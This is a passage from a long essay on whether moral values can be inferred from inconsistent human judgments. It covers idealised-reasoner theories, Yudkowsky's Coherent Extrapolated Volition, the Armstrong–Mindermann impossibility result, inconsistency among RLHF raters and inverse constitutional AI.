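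Kumar and May expect arguments to work better over years and among people who trust each other. They describe Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, known for picketing military funerals. She left in 2012 after friends she had made on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. She says their kindness made her willing to listen, but that she might never have changed her mind without the arguments. Kumar and May also credit consistency reasoning with part of the decline in prejudice against gay people, since many people discovered that someone they already admired was gay. That is plausible, but laws, television and generational change also influenced attitudes, and Phelps-Roper is a single case.

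### Choosing between a rule and a gamble

In the studies of trolleys and organs, people had little opportunity to say which side of a conflict they considered the mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people that opportunity with rules for choosing between lotteries, which economists call axioms. One axiom is independence. Suppose someone prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. If we divide both probabilities by four, independence requires her to prefer a 25 percent chance of $3,000 to a 20 percent chance of $4,000, but many people switch to the $4,000.

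Nielsen and Rehbeck first gave participants an incentive to say which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke an axiom they had picked, they could revise the choices or withdraw their support for the axiom. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. Sixty percent of participants had picked all six axioms, but 65 percent picked none of the control rules, so most weren't just agreeing with every rule they saw.

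Unlike Horne's participants, who kept the verdict and weakened the rule, people here often kept the rule and changed their choice. They may have felt some pressure to do so. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes this kind of experiment as involving some "education" or "preaching", because the researchers explain the axioms and then confront people with their inconsistency. In an older experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many people kept violating independence even after reading an argument for it.

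The result probably transfers poorly to moral principles. Most people don't have strong feelings about a 20 percent chance of $4,000, so they can treat a choice that breaks a rule as an arithmetic mistake. Someone who thinks it is monstrous to kill a patient for his organs is unlikely to see that judgment as a mistake. Political principles add another difficulty, because revising a judgment may mean siding with the other party.

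The procedure would transfer well. A researcher could ask people whether they accept various moral principles, some of them implausible, and then ask for verdicts on cases that vary who benefits. People whose answers conflict could revise the principle, the verdict or neither, and answer again some weeks later. If they mostly kept their verdicts, the verdicts would be better evidence of what they value than the principles. If they mostly kept their principles, even when the verdict they gave up had favoured their own side, the researcher would have good reason to take stated principles more seriously.

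## Would ideal reasoners be consistent, and would they agree?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who answered within minutes, knew little about the question and often had a party to defend. A philosopher can accept all these results and still deny that they show what people value. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Whether the marriage is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew this. Similarly, a voter who stops supporting states' rights when her party wins may be making a mistake she would correct if she had the facts and time to think. If so, the surveys recorded her mistakes, and her real values are those of an ideal reasoner, an imagined version of her who has full information, reasons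 without error and has removed her inconsistencies.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. Uhlmann's participants overwhelmingly said that race should not matter, so a researcher who corrected for its influence would be doing what they asked. When people's choices between lotteries broke a rule they had endorsed, many changed their choices, and people rely less on their party when they have clear information about a policy. But instructions to think harder made little difference to philosophers or partisans. Better-informed people would probably differ from the people surveyed, but no experiment can give anyone full information and perfect reasoning, so we have only arguments about what ideal reasoners would think.

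An ideal reasoner is consistent by definition, but it is much less clear whether two ideal reasoners would agree. If they wouldn't, idealising everyone might only replace one set of disagreements with another.

### What different philosophers idealise

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all vividly at once, has no personal stake or special attachments, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with the view that morality depends on God's commands, since both define morality by how a certain kind of being responds. Firth's observer would know whether the man on the footbridge was called Chip or Tyrone, but the name wouldn't affect her judgment. The theory also avoids partisan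 bias by assuming an observer who belongs to no party.

Richard Brandt complained that reflective equilibrium can turn prejudices into a coherent fiction, and he started instead from a person's own desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly recalls the relevant facts without anyone pressing a view on them. A man who grew up poor and hoards money might stop wanting to after reminding himself many times that he has plenty. If he still wanted to hoard it, the desire would count as rational, however odd it looked. But vividness can also mislead, since a surgeon who pictured every incision beforehand might lose the will to operate.

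Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed, error-free version of him would want his actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated. A Lonnie who understood the problem would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even if he wasn't thirsty himself.

David Lewis (1989) held that to value something is to want to want it. Many smokers want cigarettes but wish they didn't, so by this definition they don't value them. He counted something as a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Lewis left open how many people "we" includes, and so whether different groups might have different values.

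Michael Smith made the boldest claim in 1994, when he argued that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances, whatever they had wanted at the start. He counted people as fully rational if they had all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and had worked their desires into a unified set by something like reflective equilibrium. If such people wouldn't all want the same thing, he thought, there are no moral facts. Brandt's and Railton's accounts of a person's good don't require such agreement, because a person's starting desires can still affect the result.

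### 1. A coherent person can be monstrous

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that we can imagine an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make people suffer. He knows all the facts, makes no logical mistakes and has no desire that conflicts with his aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Street accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people for fun.

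The argument is that idealising someone adds facts and removes contradictions. He can use facts to work out how to get what he wants, and logic to find which of his wants conflict, but neither gives him a new ultimate aim. Two people who start with sufficiently different aims can therefore still disagree when both are fully informed and coherent.

Derek Parfit invented a less violent eccentric, who cares about all his own pain except pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Suppose his feelings change at midnight, when Tuesday begins, and he regrets the agonising operation he booked for that day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that his earlier and later selves are then effectively at war. Each self may be coherent at the time, so removing his inconsistencies could mean making him consistent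 either at each moment or over his whole life. Partisans raise the same problem. A senator who strengthens the presidency while his party holds it, and attacks the same powers four years later when the other party does, may never hold two conflicting beliefs at once.

Christine Korsgaard denies that Caligula could be coherent. She argues that anyone who values anything relies on their own capacity to choose their ends, which she calls humanity, and so must value it in themselves and in everyone else. Critics reply that something can be necessary for valuing things without being valuable for its own sake. Oxygen is an example, since nobody could value anything without it.

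Other philosophers accept that Caligula may be coherent but think something else is wrong with him. James Lenman thinks people have to work out moral questions together, so Caligula's failure is political. Dale Dorsey thinks Caligula's way of life is socially dysfunctional and defeats itself. Neither shows that Caligula would change his mind if he reasoned better, though both may be right about what is wrong with him. Street has since explored another way that agents might come to agree. Every agent becomes attached to things and loses them, and an ethics of compassion might be the best solution to that problem for all of them, though it is hard to see why Caligula would think so.

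The Caligula example shows that coherence doesn't guarantee agreement, but we can't infer from a hypothetical case how often real people would still disagree if they were coherent. Most people already dislike suffering and need to get along with others, so their starting points are much closer to each other's than to his.

### 2. One mind may be unable to compare every life

A fully informed adviser has to know what each possible life would be like from the inside. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel doubted that one person could know this about all of them. His best-known example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. An adviser who knows about the alternatives can't experience that life as the Amish person does, because not knowing about them is part of the experience.

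The adviser could instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But we would have no obvious reason to trust whatever personality results. Sobel also worried that the adviser might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised a related doubt in 1995. According to a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, she argued that a person normally has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate a certain life. An adviser who could appreciate both a monk's life and a gambler's might be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. The reviewer thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine but doesn't show that one is impossible.

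Rosati also argued that a fully informed self has no authority over the person it came from, partly because people have ideals about what to become that conflict with their present motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that these ideals are among a person's motives, so the fully informed self can take them into account when advising that person. That seems right, though the adviser must still decide how much weight to give the ideals when they conflict with everything else the person wants.

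More knowledge doesn't always help an adviser choose between two possible lives, even if the adviser can imagine both perfectly. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. She may know this in advance and still have no stable preference to act on.

These objections are strongest for questions about how to live. A person doesn't need experience of different ways of life, such as a monk's, to judge whether a president may appoint officials without the Senate. But some political questions depend on experience. Someone who has always lived in a state run by her own party may need more than statistics to understand what it is like to depend on the federal government for protection.

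### 3. The order of the arguments might decide the result

A reasoner who accepts a new argument only if it fits what she already believes can reach different conclusions depending on which argument she hears first. Suppose one argument concludes that people in each state should make their own laws on personal matters, and another concludes that people's rights should not change when they cross a state border. If she hears the argument for local self-government first, she accepts it and rejects the argument for equal rights, and if the order is reversed, she does the opposite. Either way, she has heard both arguments and her views are consistent.

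She could do better by hearing both arguments before accepting either. She would then need some way to weigh them, and a person's sense of what makes an argument strong also depends on what she has read and whom she has talked to. Alternatively, she could work out what she would conclude after hearing the arguments in every possible order, and keep only the conclusions common to all of them. An imaginary reasoner could work through all 3,628,800 orders of ten arguments, but she might be left with few conclusions on the questions people actually argue about.

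Time to reflect didn't shrink the order effect among philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. This is weak evidence about ideal reasoners, since the participants had minutes rather than years and couldn't see the pattern in their own answers. An ideal reasoner would know about order effects and could go back over the cases as often as she liked. Some dependence on order seems likely to remain when two arguments are almost equally strong, but nobody knows how often that happens.

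### 4. It is unclear what idealising is for

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asked what entitles these philosophers to idealise people. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery can make the watch wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no such reason to check. Similarly, idealising a person makes sense if she is trying to discover a moral fact that doesn't depend on her. But many philosophers who idealise think there is no such fact, and that things are valuable because of people's responses. They therefore need another reason to count her careful responses for more than her hurried ones.

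Sobel answered that philosophers of this kind have their own reason to idealise. They care about a person's attitude towards an option as it really is, which she can't have if she is wrong about what the option is like. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart is picturing a marriage that isn't available. Enoch disagreed in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He observed that philosophers who ground morality in people's responses usually privilege some of those responses instead of counting them all.

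Another answer is that morality might work like colour. Being red may only be a matter of how things look to people, yet we still judge a shirt's colour in daylight instead of under a red lamp. Jaffro doubts this comparison in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*. Criticising Smith's theory, he argues that a responsible person weighs many different moral considerations, which is a different kind of response from seeing a colour.

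Sobel's answer works well for factual information, but less well for the other things philosophers add, such as calm or impartiality. A loyal Republican could say that loyalty is one of the things she values, and that a version of her without it would have someone else's values. We could remove her loyalty only if she wishes she were less loyal, but the same rule would let people lose their better impulses too. For example, a man who regards his pity as a weakness would have an ideal self without pity.

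### 5. Some disagreements may survive reflection

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that not all real moral disagreements result from error. They used the term "defusing explanations" for those that trace a disagreement to ignorance of the facts, self-interest or bad reasoning. They thought a disagreement would probably continue under ideal conditions if it had no such explanation.

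One of their examples comes from a study of attitudes to honour in the United States by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. Employers received a letter from a supposed job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had slept with the applicant's fiancée and boasted about it in public. Employers in the South and West tended to reply more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, the replies showed no such regional difference. Doris and Plakias found no sign that northerners and southerners disagreed about the facts or that either group reasoned worse. They also cited an unpublished study of a story in which an official frames an innocent man to stop a riot. Chinese participants were less inclined than Americans to blame the official and more inclined to blame the rioters.

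None of these people had much time to reflect or anyone to argue with, so the studies show only that they disagreed. Doris and Plakias inferred that the disagreement would persist among ideal reasoners because they saw no obvious mistake behind it. That is weak evidence of what people would think if they corrected every mistake. Southerners, for example, may have had different beliefs about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass.

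Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser shared some of these doubts and proposed a different example in 2010. Most Westerners treat harmful actions as worse than harmful omissions, but people in a rural Mayan community did not seem to. This is a better candidate for a basic disagreement, because beliefs about insults or crime can't easily explain it. But Westerners also disagree with each other about omissions, and some philosophers reject the distinction after studying it for years.

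### How far error and self-interest explain disagreement

People who expect ideal reasoners to agree can cite moral change as evidence. Defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many also profited from slavery. Most of the defences disappeared as the beliefs lost credibility and the profits ended. Smith made a similar argument from the abolition of slavery and other reforms. He also thought many disagreements persist because one side relies on authority, such as religious authority, instead of reasoning freely.

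The argument about factual error is strong wherever people's judgments depend on predictions. Two voters who both want poor families to do well may disagree over a welfare plan because one thinks it will stop people from working. If they learned what the plan would do, they might well agree. But facts and values are hard to separate in practice. People who oppose abortion tend to think life begins at conception, and as Haidt pointed out, their opposition could have produced that belief.

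Self-interest is different, because learning all the facts doesn't remove it. A fully informed slaveholder would still know that slavery made him rich. To get agreement, a philosopher would have to idealise people as Firth did, by removing their personal stake. Brandt's therapy or Railton's adviser might leave the slaveholder wanting what he wants now. Defenders of agreement therefore can't explain a dispute by self-interest and then rely on an ideal reasoner who is still self-interested to settle it.

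Removing inconsistencies can make people disagree more, as it did when Barak-Corren and colleagues showed people two trolley cases together. Alexander's dispute with his former girlfriend over creating extra happy people is another difficult case for the claim that ideal reasoners would agree, since neither had an obvious personal stake in it. If we treat every disagreement, including this one, as proof that someone is still making a mistake, then no evidence could count against that claim.

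Ideal reasoners would probably agree much more than actual people do about policies aimed at shared goals. But there is little reason to expect them to agree on everything, particularly on how to weigh goals such as liberty and equality against each other.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using humanity's idealised wishes as the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky described the goal but did not address the technical problem of building such a system.

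In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include killing Steve, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea.

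Yudkowsky used three terms for what can go wrong. Spread means that the prediction is uncertain, as when Fred might go on to want any of several things. Muddle means that his wishes contradict each other. For example, he would reject a banana if he got one but complain if he didn't. Bykvist's reluctant spouse has the same problem. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred, who would readily agree if the distance were short but find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible if it were long.

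In Yudkowsky's proposal, when people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI considers how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong and clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If the outcome depends on choices that people haven't made yet, it should leave the options open. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut down safely. Yudkowsky revised part of this while writing, because he worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first design. He came to regard the rules about how much agreement an action needs as features that humanity might choose later.

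If ideal reasoners' conclusions depend on the order in which they hear arguments, that would appear as spread under this proposal. The AI might then have little to do, but it wouldn't pick a side at random. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts matter more, because the AI needs some way to turn a person into a better-informed version of herself. If different methods produce different people, the programmers' choice of method may determine the result. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers' choices could have a huge effect. He hoped to limit it by letting the process rewrite itself, but different starting designs could still lead to different final ones.

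Enoch's question has less force against Yudkowsky's proposal. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that ideal adviser theories are usually meant to explain what goodness is, while Yudkowsky's proposal is only a way of finding a good approximation to it. Yudkowsky wrote that the result would have no moral authority and that people wouldn't be obliged to agree with it. His proposal only requires idealised wishes to be a safer guide than the orders people would give on the spot.

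Caligula would be a more serious problem if many people were like him. Yudkowsky imagined that 80 percent of people might turn out selfish even after extrapolation. They might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create conscious beings and torture them, since the selfish majority would lose nothing by it. He refused to rule this out by writing a list of rights into the design, because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else. Instead he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This limits how far one person can steer the outcome, but it relies on the judge's unidealised values to recognise a terrible one.

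People might also have too little in common for the AI to act on. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a grid simulation will eventually die out. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because much of the difference comes from what the two have learned, and extrapolation would give both the same knowledge. They probably also agree on much that neither would think to mention, such as not wanting their children to starve.

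### An idealised partisan and states' power

Suppose Anna, a Democrat, and Ben, a Republican, disagree about abortion, and each defends states' rights only when the other party controls the federal government. If they both learned everything, including the results of future elections, and removed their inconsistencies, each could keep the principle of states' rights, drop it or replace it.

Suppose Anna favours the Democrats' abortion policy, Ben favours the Republicans', and each cares only about how many people live under the policy they favour. Suppose also that Democrats will control Washington for 12 of the next 20 years and Republicans for the other 8, that states with half the population will always have Democratic governments and the rest Republican ones, and that each party enacts its own policy wherever it can. If Washington always decides, Anna's policy will apply to everyone 60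 percent of the time, and Ben's 40 percent. If the states always decide, each policy will apply to half the population all the time. Anna will therefore prefer a permanent rule that Washington decides, and Ben a permanent rule that the states do. They disagree even though both are consistent and know the same facts.

Anna would do even better if she could change the rule after every election. With national control in the 12 Democratic years and state control in the other eight, her policy would cover an average of 80 percent of the population. Full information could therefore make her switch sides on states' rights more reliably than any real voter does. She wouldn't be contradicting herself, because her only principle is about abortion policy, but she would have to stop saying that states' rights matter in themselves.

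If Anna does value local self-government for its own sake, she may keep the principle and accept that some states will pass laws she hates. Or she may replace it with a narrower one, such as that states may add to nationally guaranteed rights but not take them away. That would let her support both California's emission standards and a national right to same-sex marriage, whoever is president. Ben might settle on a different rule, such as that the federal government may limit how much states regulate business but should leave moral questions to them. Most Americans seem to have a real but weak attachment to states' power, so many of them seem most likely to adopt a narrower principle. People who think mainly about policy outcomes would probably drop the original principle altogether.

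The answer also depends on which philosopher's account of an ideal reasoner we use. Firth's observer belongs to no party, so it has no partisan motive to reverse its position. Railton's adviser might know who will win every election, but Anna doesn't, so he could reasonably tell her to want a fixed rule that protects her when she loses, even though he wouldn't need that protection. Smith would expect Anna and Ben to end up with the same view, and if they still disagree, he would have to say that at least one of them isn't yet fully rational.

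Yudkowsky did not want people to spend time on such questions. He required a donation from anyone who wanted to argue about the results of extrapolation on his mailing list, starting at $10 for 48 hours, and wrote that the AI's initial design would not mention Democrats or Republicans. Under his original rules, Anna's and Ben's wishes about states' power would largely cancel out, and the AI would leave the matter alone. They might still agree that no president should have the power to cancel elections, because both know that their party will be out of power for years at a time.

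Yudkowsky recommended much more restraint for people dealing with other people than for an AI. He thought a friend should not extrapolate someone's wishes beyond what that person would readily agree with. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. A researcher who told Anna that her ideal self had given up on states' rights would be in much the same position as the politician.

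## Inferring values from inconsistent answers

A researcher with thousands of conflicting answers can ask people to resolve the conflicts, or try to work out what ideal versions of those people would say. The researcher can also fit a statistical model to estimate the values that best explain the answers. AI developers do something like this when they train chatbots on people's choices between possible replies. Such a model always produces a result, even if the people had no settled values.

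### Scores from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model, which Boerstler and colleagues fitted to choices between kidney patients, gives each option a score. The logistic function, an S-shaped curve, converts the difference between two options' scores into the probability that someone picks one over the other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

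The model can still fit scores to contradictory answers because it treats the contradictions as chance. Suppose people choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. No ranking fits this pattern. The best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, as if people were indifferent between them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. First, people compare pairs of replies or rate single ones. Then a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences by giving each reply a score. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. The reward model also scores replies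 that nobody has rated, so a mistake about what the raters wanted can affect conversations they never saw.

### A score for presidential power

The model's conclusions depend on which features of a case its designer includes. For example, Posner and Sunstein swapped Bush and Obama in a survey question on recess appointments. Weighting the four groups equally and counting everyone who wasn't opposed as approving gives an approval rate of 62 percent when the president came from the respondent's own party, 21.5 percent when he came from the other, and 41.75 percent overall.

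Approving or disapproving is a choice between two options, so the Bradley–Terry formula applies. If disapproval has a score of zero, the score for approval is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.4175 / 0.5825) ≈ −0.33

This looks like mild public doubt about the practice, but the interpretation changes if the model also includes whether the president belongs to the respondent's party.

| President | Approval | Score |
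|---|---|---|
| Either party, pooled | 41.75% | −0.33 |
| Respondent's own party | 62% | +0.49 |
| The other party | 21.5% | −1.30 |

The odds of approval are about six times higher when the president belongs to the respondent's own party. Someone who knew only the pooled score would guess that every respondent disapproved and be right 58 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for someone who also knew the parties. Taking party into account also shows that "mild doubt" does not describe respondents' answers about their own party's president or about the other party's.

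But the feature improves prediction because it captures party loyalty, which few people would state as a principle. If the designer keeps it, the system will infer that people want presidents from their own party to have a power that other presidents lack, and no law could grant that to both parties.

Removing the feature isn't straightforward either, because the designer has to decide which president people should be judging. The answer could be 62 percent, 21.5 percent or something in between. Choosing the midpoint of the two scores, −0.40 or 40 percent approval, assumes that liking one president distorts people's judgment exactly as much as disliking the other. But perhaps people think clearly about the dangers of a power only when an opponent holds it, which would make 21.5 percent the better guide. A larger survey would measure the loyalty more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether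 the loyalty is a value or a mistake.

### Why more data would not settle it

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this problem is general. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. They imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which gives how much the person values each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

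Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any values can fit any behaviour. Their short proof pairs whatever values we attribute to someone with a planner that ignores those values and does what the person does. Less extreme pairings work too. If a Democrat opposes recess appointments under Bush but supports them under Obama, each pairing in the table would explain her answers.

| What she values | How she goes wrong |
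|---|---|
| Power for her own party | She doesn't |
| Limits on every president | She makes exceptions for presidents she likes |
| Strong presidents | She loses her nerve when an opponent is in office |
| Power for the other party | She always gives the answer she likes least |

If her own explanation of her answers counts as behaviour, it can't settle the matter either. She might say that party shouldn't matter, but to rely on that, the observer would have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own values.

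A system that acts on the wrong set of values could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann adapted an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some set of values that fits the person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible.

Many theories also fit any set of scientific observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest pairing doesn't work for values. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pairing's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that contains someone's values and planner needs only a few more lines to output her behaviour, so no pairing can be much simpler than a description of that behaviour.

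Unfortunately, some absurd pairings are about that simple. One is that she values nothing and acts from habit. Another is that she values whatever she does at each moment. A third is that she hates whatever she does and always picks the action she hates most. A programmer could write any of these by adding a few lines to a description of her behaviour.

Favouring the simplest explanation can't even distinguish a person's values from their opposites. If we take the correct pairing of values and planner, reverse all the values, and also reverse the planner so that it aims for whatever scores worst, the two changes cancel out. The predicted behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

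Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the correct pairing is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct pairing was the shortest program, but only if they already knew the correct pairing.

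The absurd pairings would be harmless if we only wanted predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, compares two theories of physics that always predict the same thing, so it makes no practical difference which one we use. The choice does matter for values, because a system that accepted the last row of the table would predict the Democrat's answers perfectly and then give power to her opponents.

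### What ordinary assumptions can do

People make such inferences all the time. If a man runs along a platform and the train leaves without him, everyone there will conclude that he wanted to catch it, even though his behavior would also fit a plan to just miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgments, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few such assumptions would be enough for a system to infer the rest from data.

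The Bradley–Terry model already assumes that people usually choose what they value more, and that they make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning call this noisy rationality. It rules out the Democrat who always gives the answer she likes least. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people also make systematic mistakes, and a model that allows only for random mistakes will treat systematic ones as values. If partisan loyalty is a mistake, this is what happened with the recess appointments.

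So ordinary assumptions can rule out the absurd interpretations, but they don't choose between the first three rows of the table, and people disagree about those. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence of such disagreement. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people differed over which choice between gambles was rational.

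A more specific assumption would help in some cases. The system could treat a feature's influence as an error if people say beforehand that the feature shouldn't count, as the students in Uhlmann's study did with race. But this relies heavily on what people say about themselves, which can change with the order of the questions.

The theorem is a decisive objection to learning values from behaviour alone, but a much weaker one to learning them from behaviour together with assumptions that the designer states openly. Other people can challenge stated assumptions more easily than ones built into a standard formula.

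### Ratings with no preference behind them

Noisy rationality also assumes that some value lies behind each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this for many of the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

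The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference to report, and that in 14 the rater had constructed one on the spot. In one of those 14, the same person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is.

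The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), gives a better idea of how consistent raters are. In it, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to comply with each of 150 requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 17 percent of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

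Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Random noise should push ratings in both directions, so the researchers conclude that inconsistent ratings are biased towards leniency.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, it is unclear how the headline figure was counted. In the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11 percent), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure may combine the two counts, or it may refer to a smaller set of requests. Second, some verdicts would probably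 change even if half the raters were dropped at random, because PluriHarms was deliberately built to include requests that people disagree about.

The second, more serious reason is that the measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in random groups of that person's scores. A ratio well below 1 counts as consistent.

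A rater who gives 90 to every request about self-harm and 10 to every request about privacy would get a very low ratio. A rater who gives 90 to the dangerous requests within each theme and 10 to the innocent ones would get a ratio of about 1 and count as inconsistent, even if he would give the same scores next week. The measure may therefore penalise people who distinguish between requests within a theme, and they may look lenient because they don't condemn the whole theme.

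The examples of people contradicting themselves are convincing, but the claim that unreliable raters are more lenient needs to be tested with repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering out unreliable raters would produce a better reward model.

A developer could instead keep all the raters and estimate a separate error rate for each. Ghafouri and colleagues object that this treats different problems as different amounts of the same noise. A rater who has no view about a greeting provides no information about values, but one whose view of a political answer depends on how they read it does provide some, which a developer would lose by ignoring it.

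### Extracting written principles from choices

A reward model's scores don't come with reasons, so researchers have tried to turn people's choices into principles that anyone can read. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic had introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process and extracted a constitution from people's choices. Their method has five steps:

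1. A language model sees two replies and which one a person preferred, and suggests principles that would explain the choice.
2. A program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the choices, recording whether it picks the preferred reply, picks the other one or doesn't apply.
5. The program keeps the principles with the most correct picks after subtracting the wrong ones.

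This method automates principle extraction. Each principle starts as an explanation of a verdict someone has already given, like Dana's excuses for keeping the $20 bill. Unlike Dana, the program then checks its explanations against other cases and throws out the ones that fail.

The researchers also tested the constitutions on choices that hadn't been used to produce them. A language model can predict most ordinary choices without a constitution, because its preferences tend to match common ones. So the researchers made the test harder by reversing people's choices, as if everyone had preferred the reply they had rejected. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's answers matched 27 percent of the reversed choices. With a constitution extracted from 65 of them, its answers matched 66 percent of 65 new ones.

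Raters would be unlikely to admit to some of the principles. In two large datasets, "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57 to 58 percent of the choices it applied to. A preference for numbered lists matched more than 70 percent in two datasets, though it applied to far fewer choices. Like partisan loyalty, these patterns help predict answers but don't show what people would endorse.

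Findeis and colleagues warned that their method can't show that raters used the principles, and that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well. This is a milder version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, also found that a list of principles doesn't determine what to do when the principles conflict. They extracted such lists, called constitutions, from three datasets using six sets of models. When a language model applied the constitutions to new choices, it was right 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Taking a majority vote across the principles was right 60.7 percent of the time. The two methods used the same principles but agreed on only 73 percent of choices.

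Language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both labelled a principle as applicable, they agreed on which reply it favoured about 73 percent of the time. A single model asked twice gave the same answer 81 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement between models could therefore come from each model's own inconsistency, with perhaps eight percentage points due to different interpretations. Either way, a model applying a vague principle has to rely on its own preferences where the principle is unclear, so predictions attributed to the constitution can actually come from the model.

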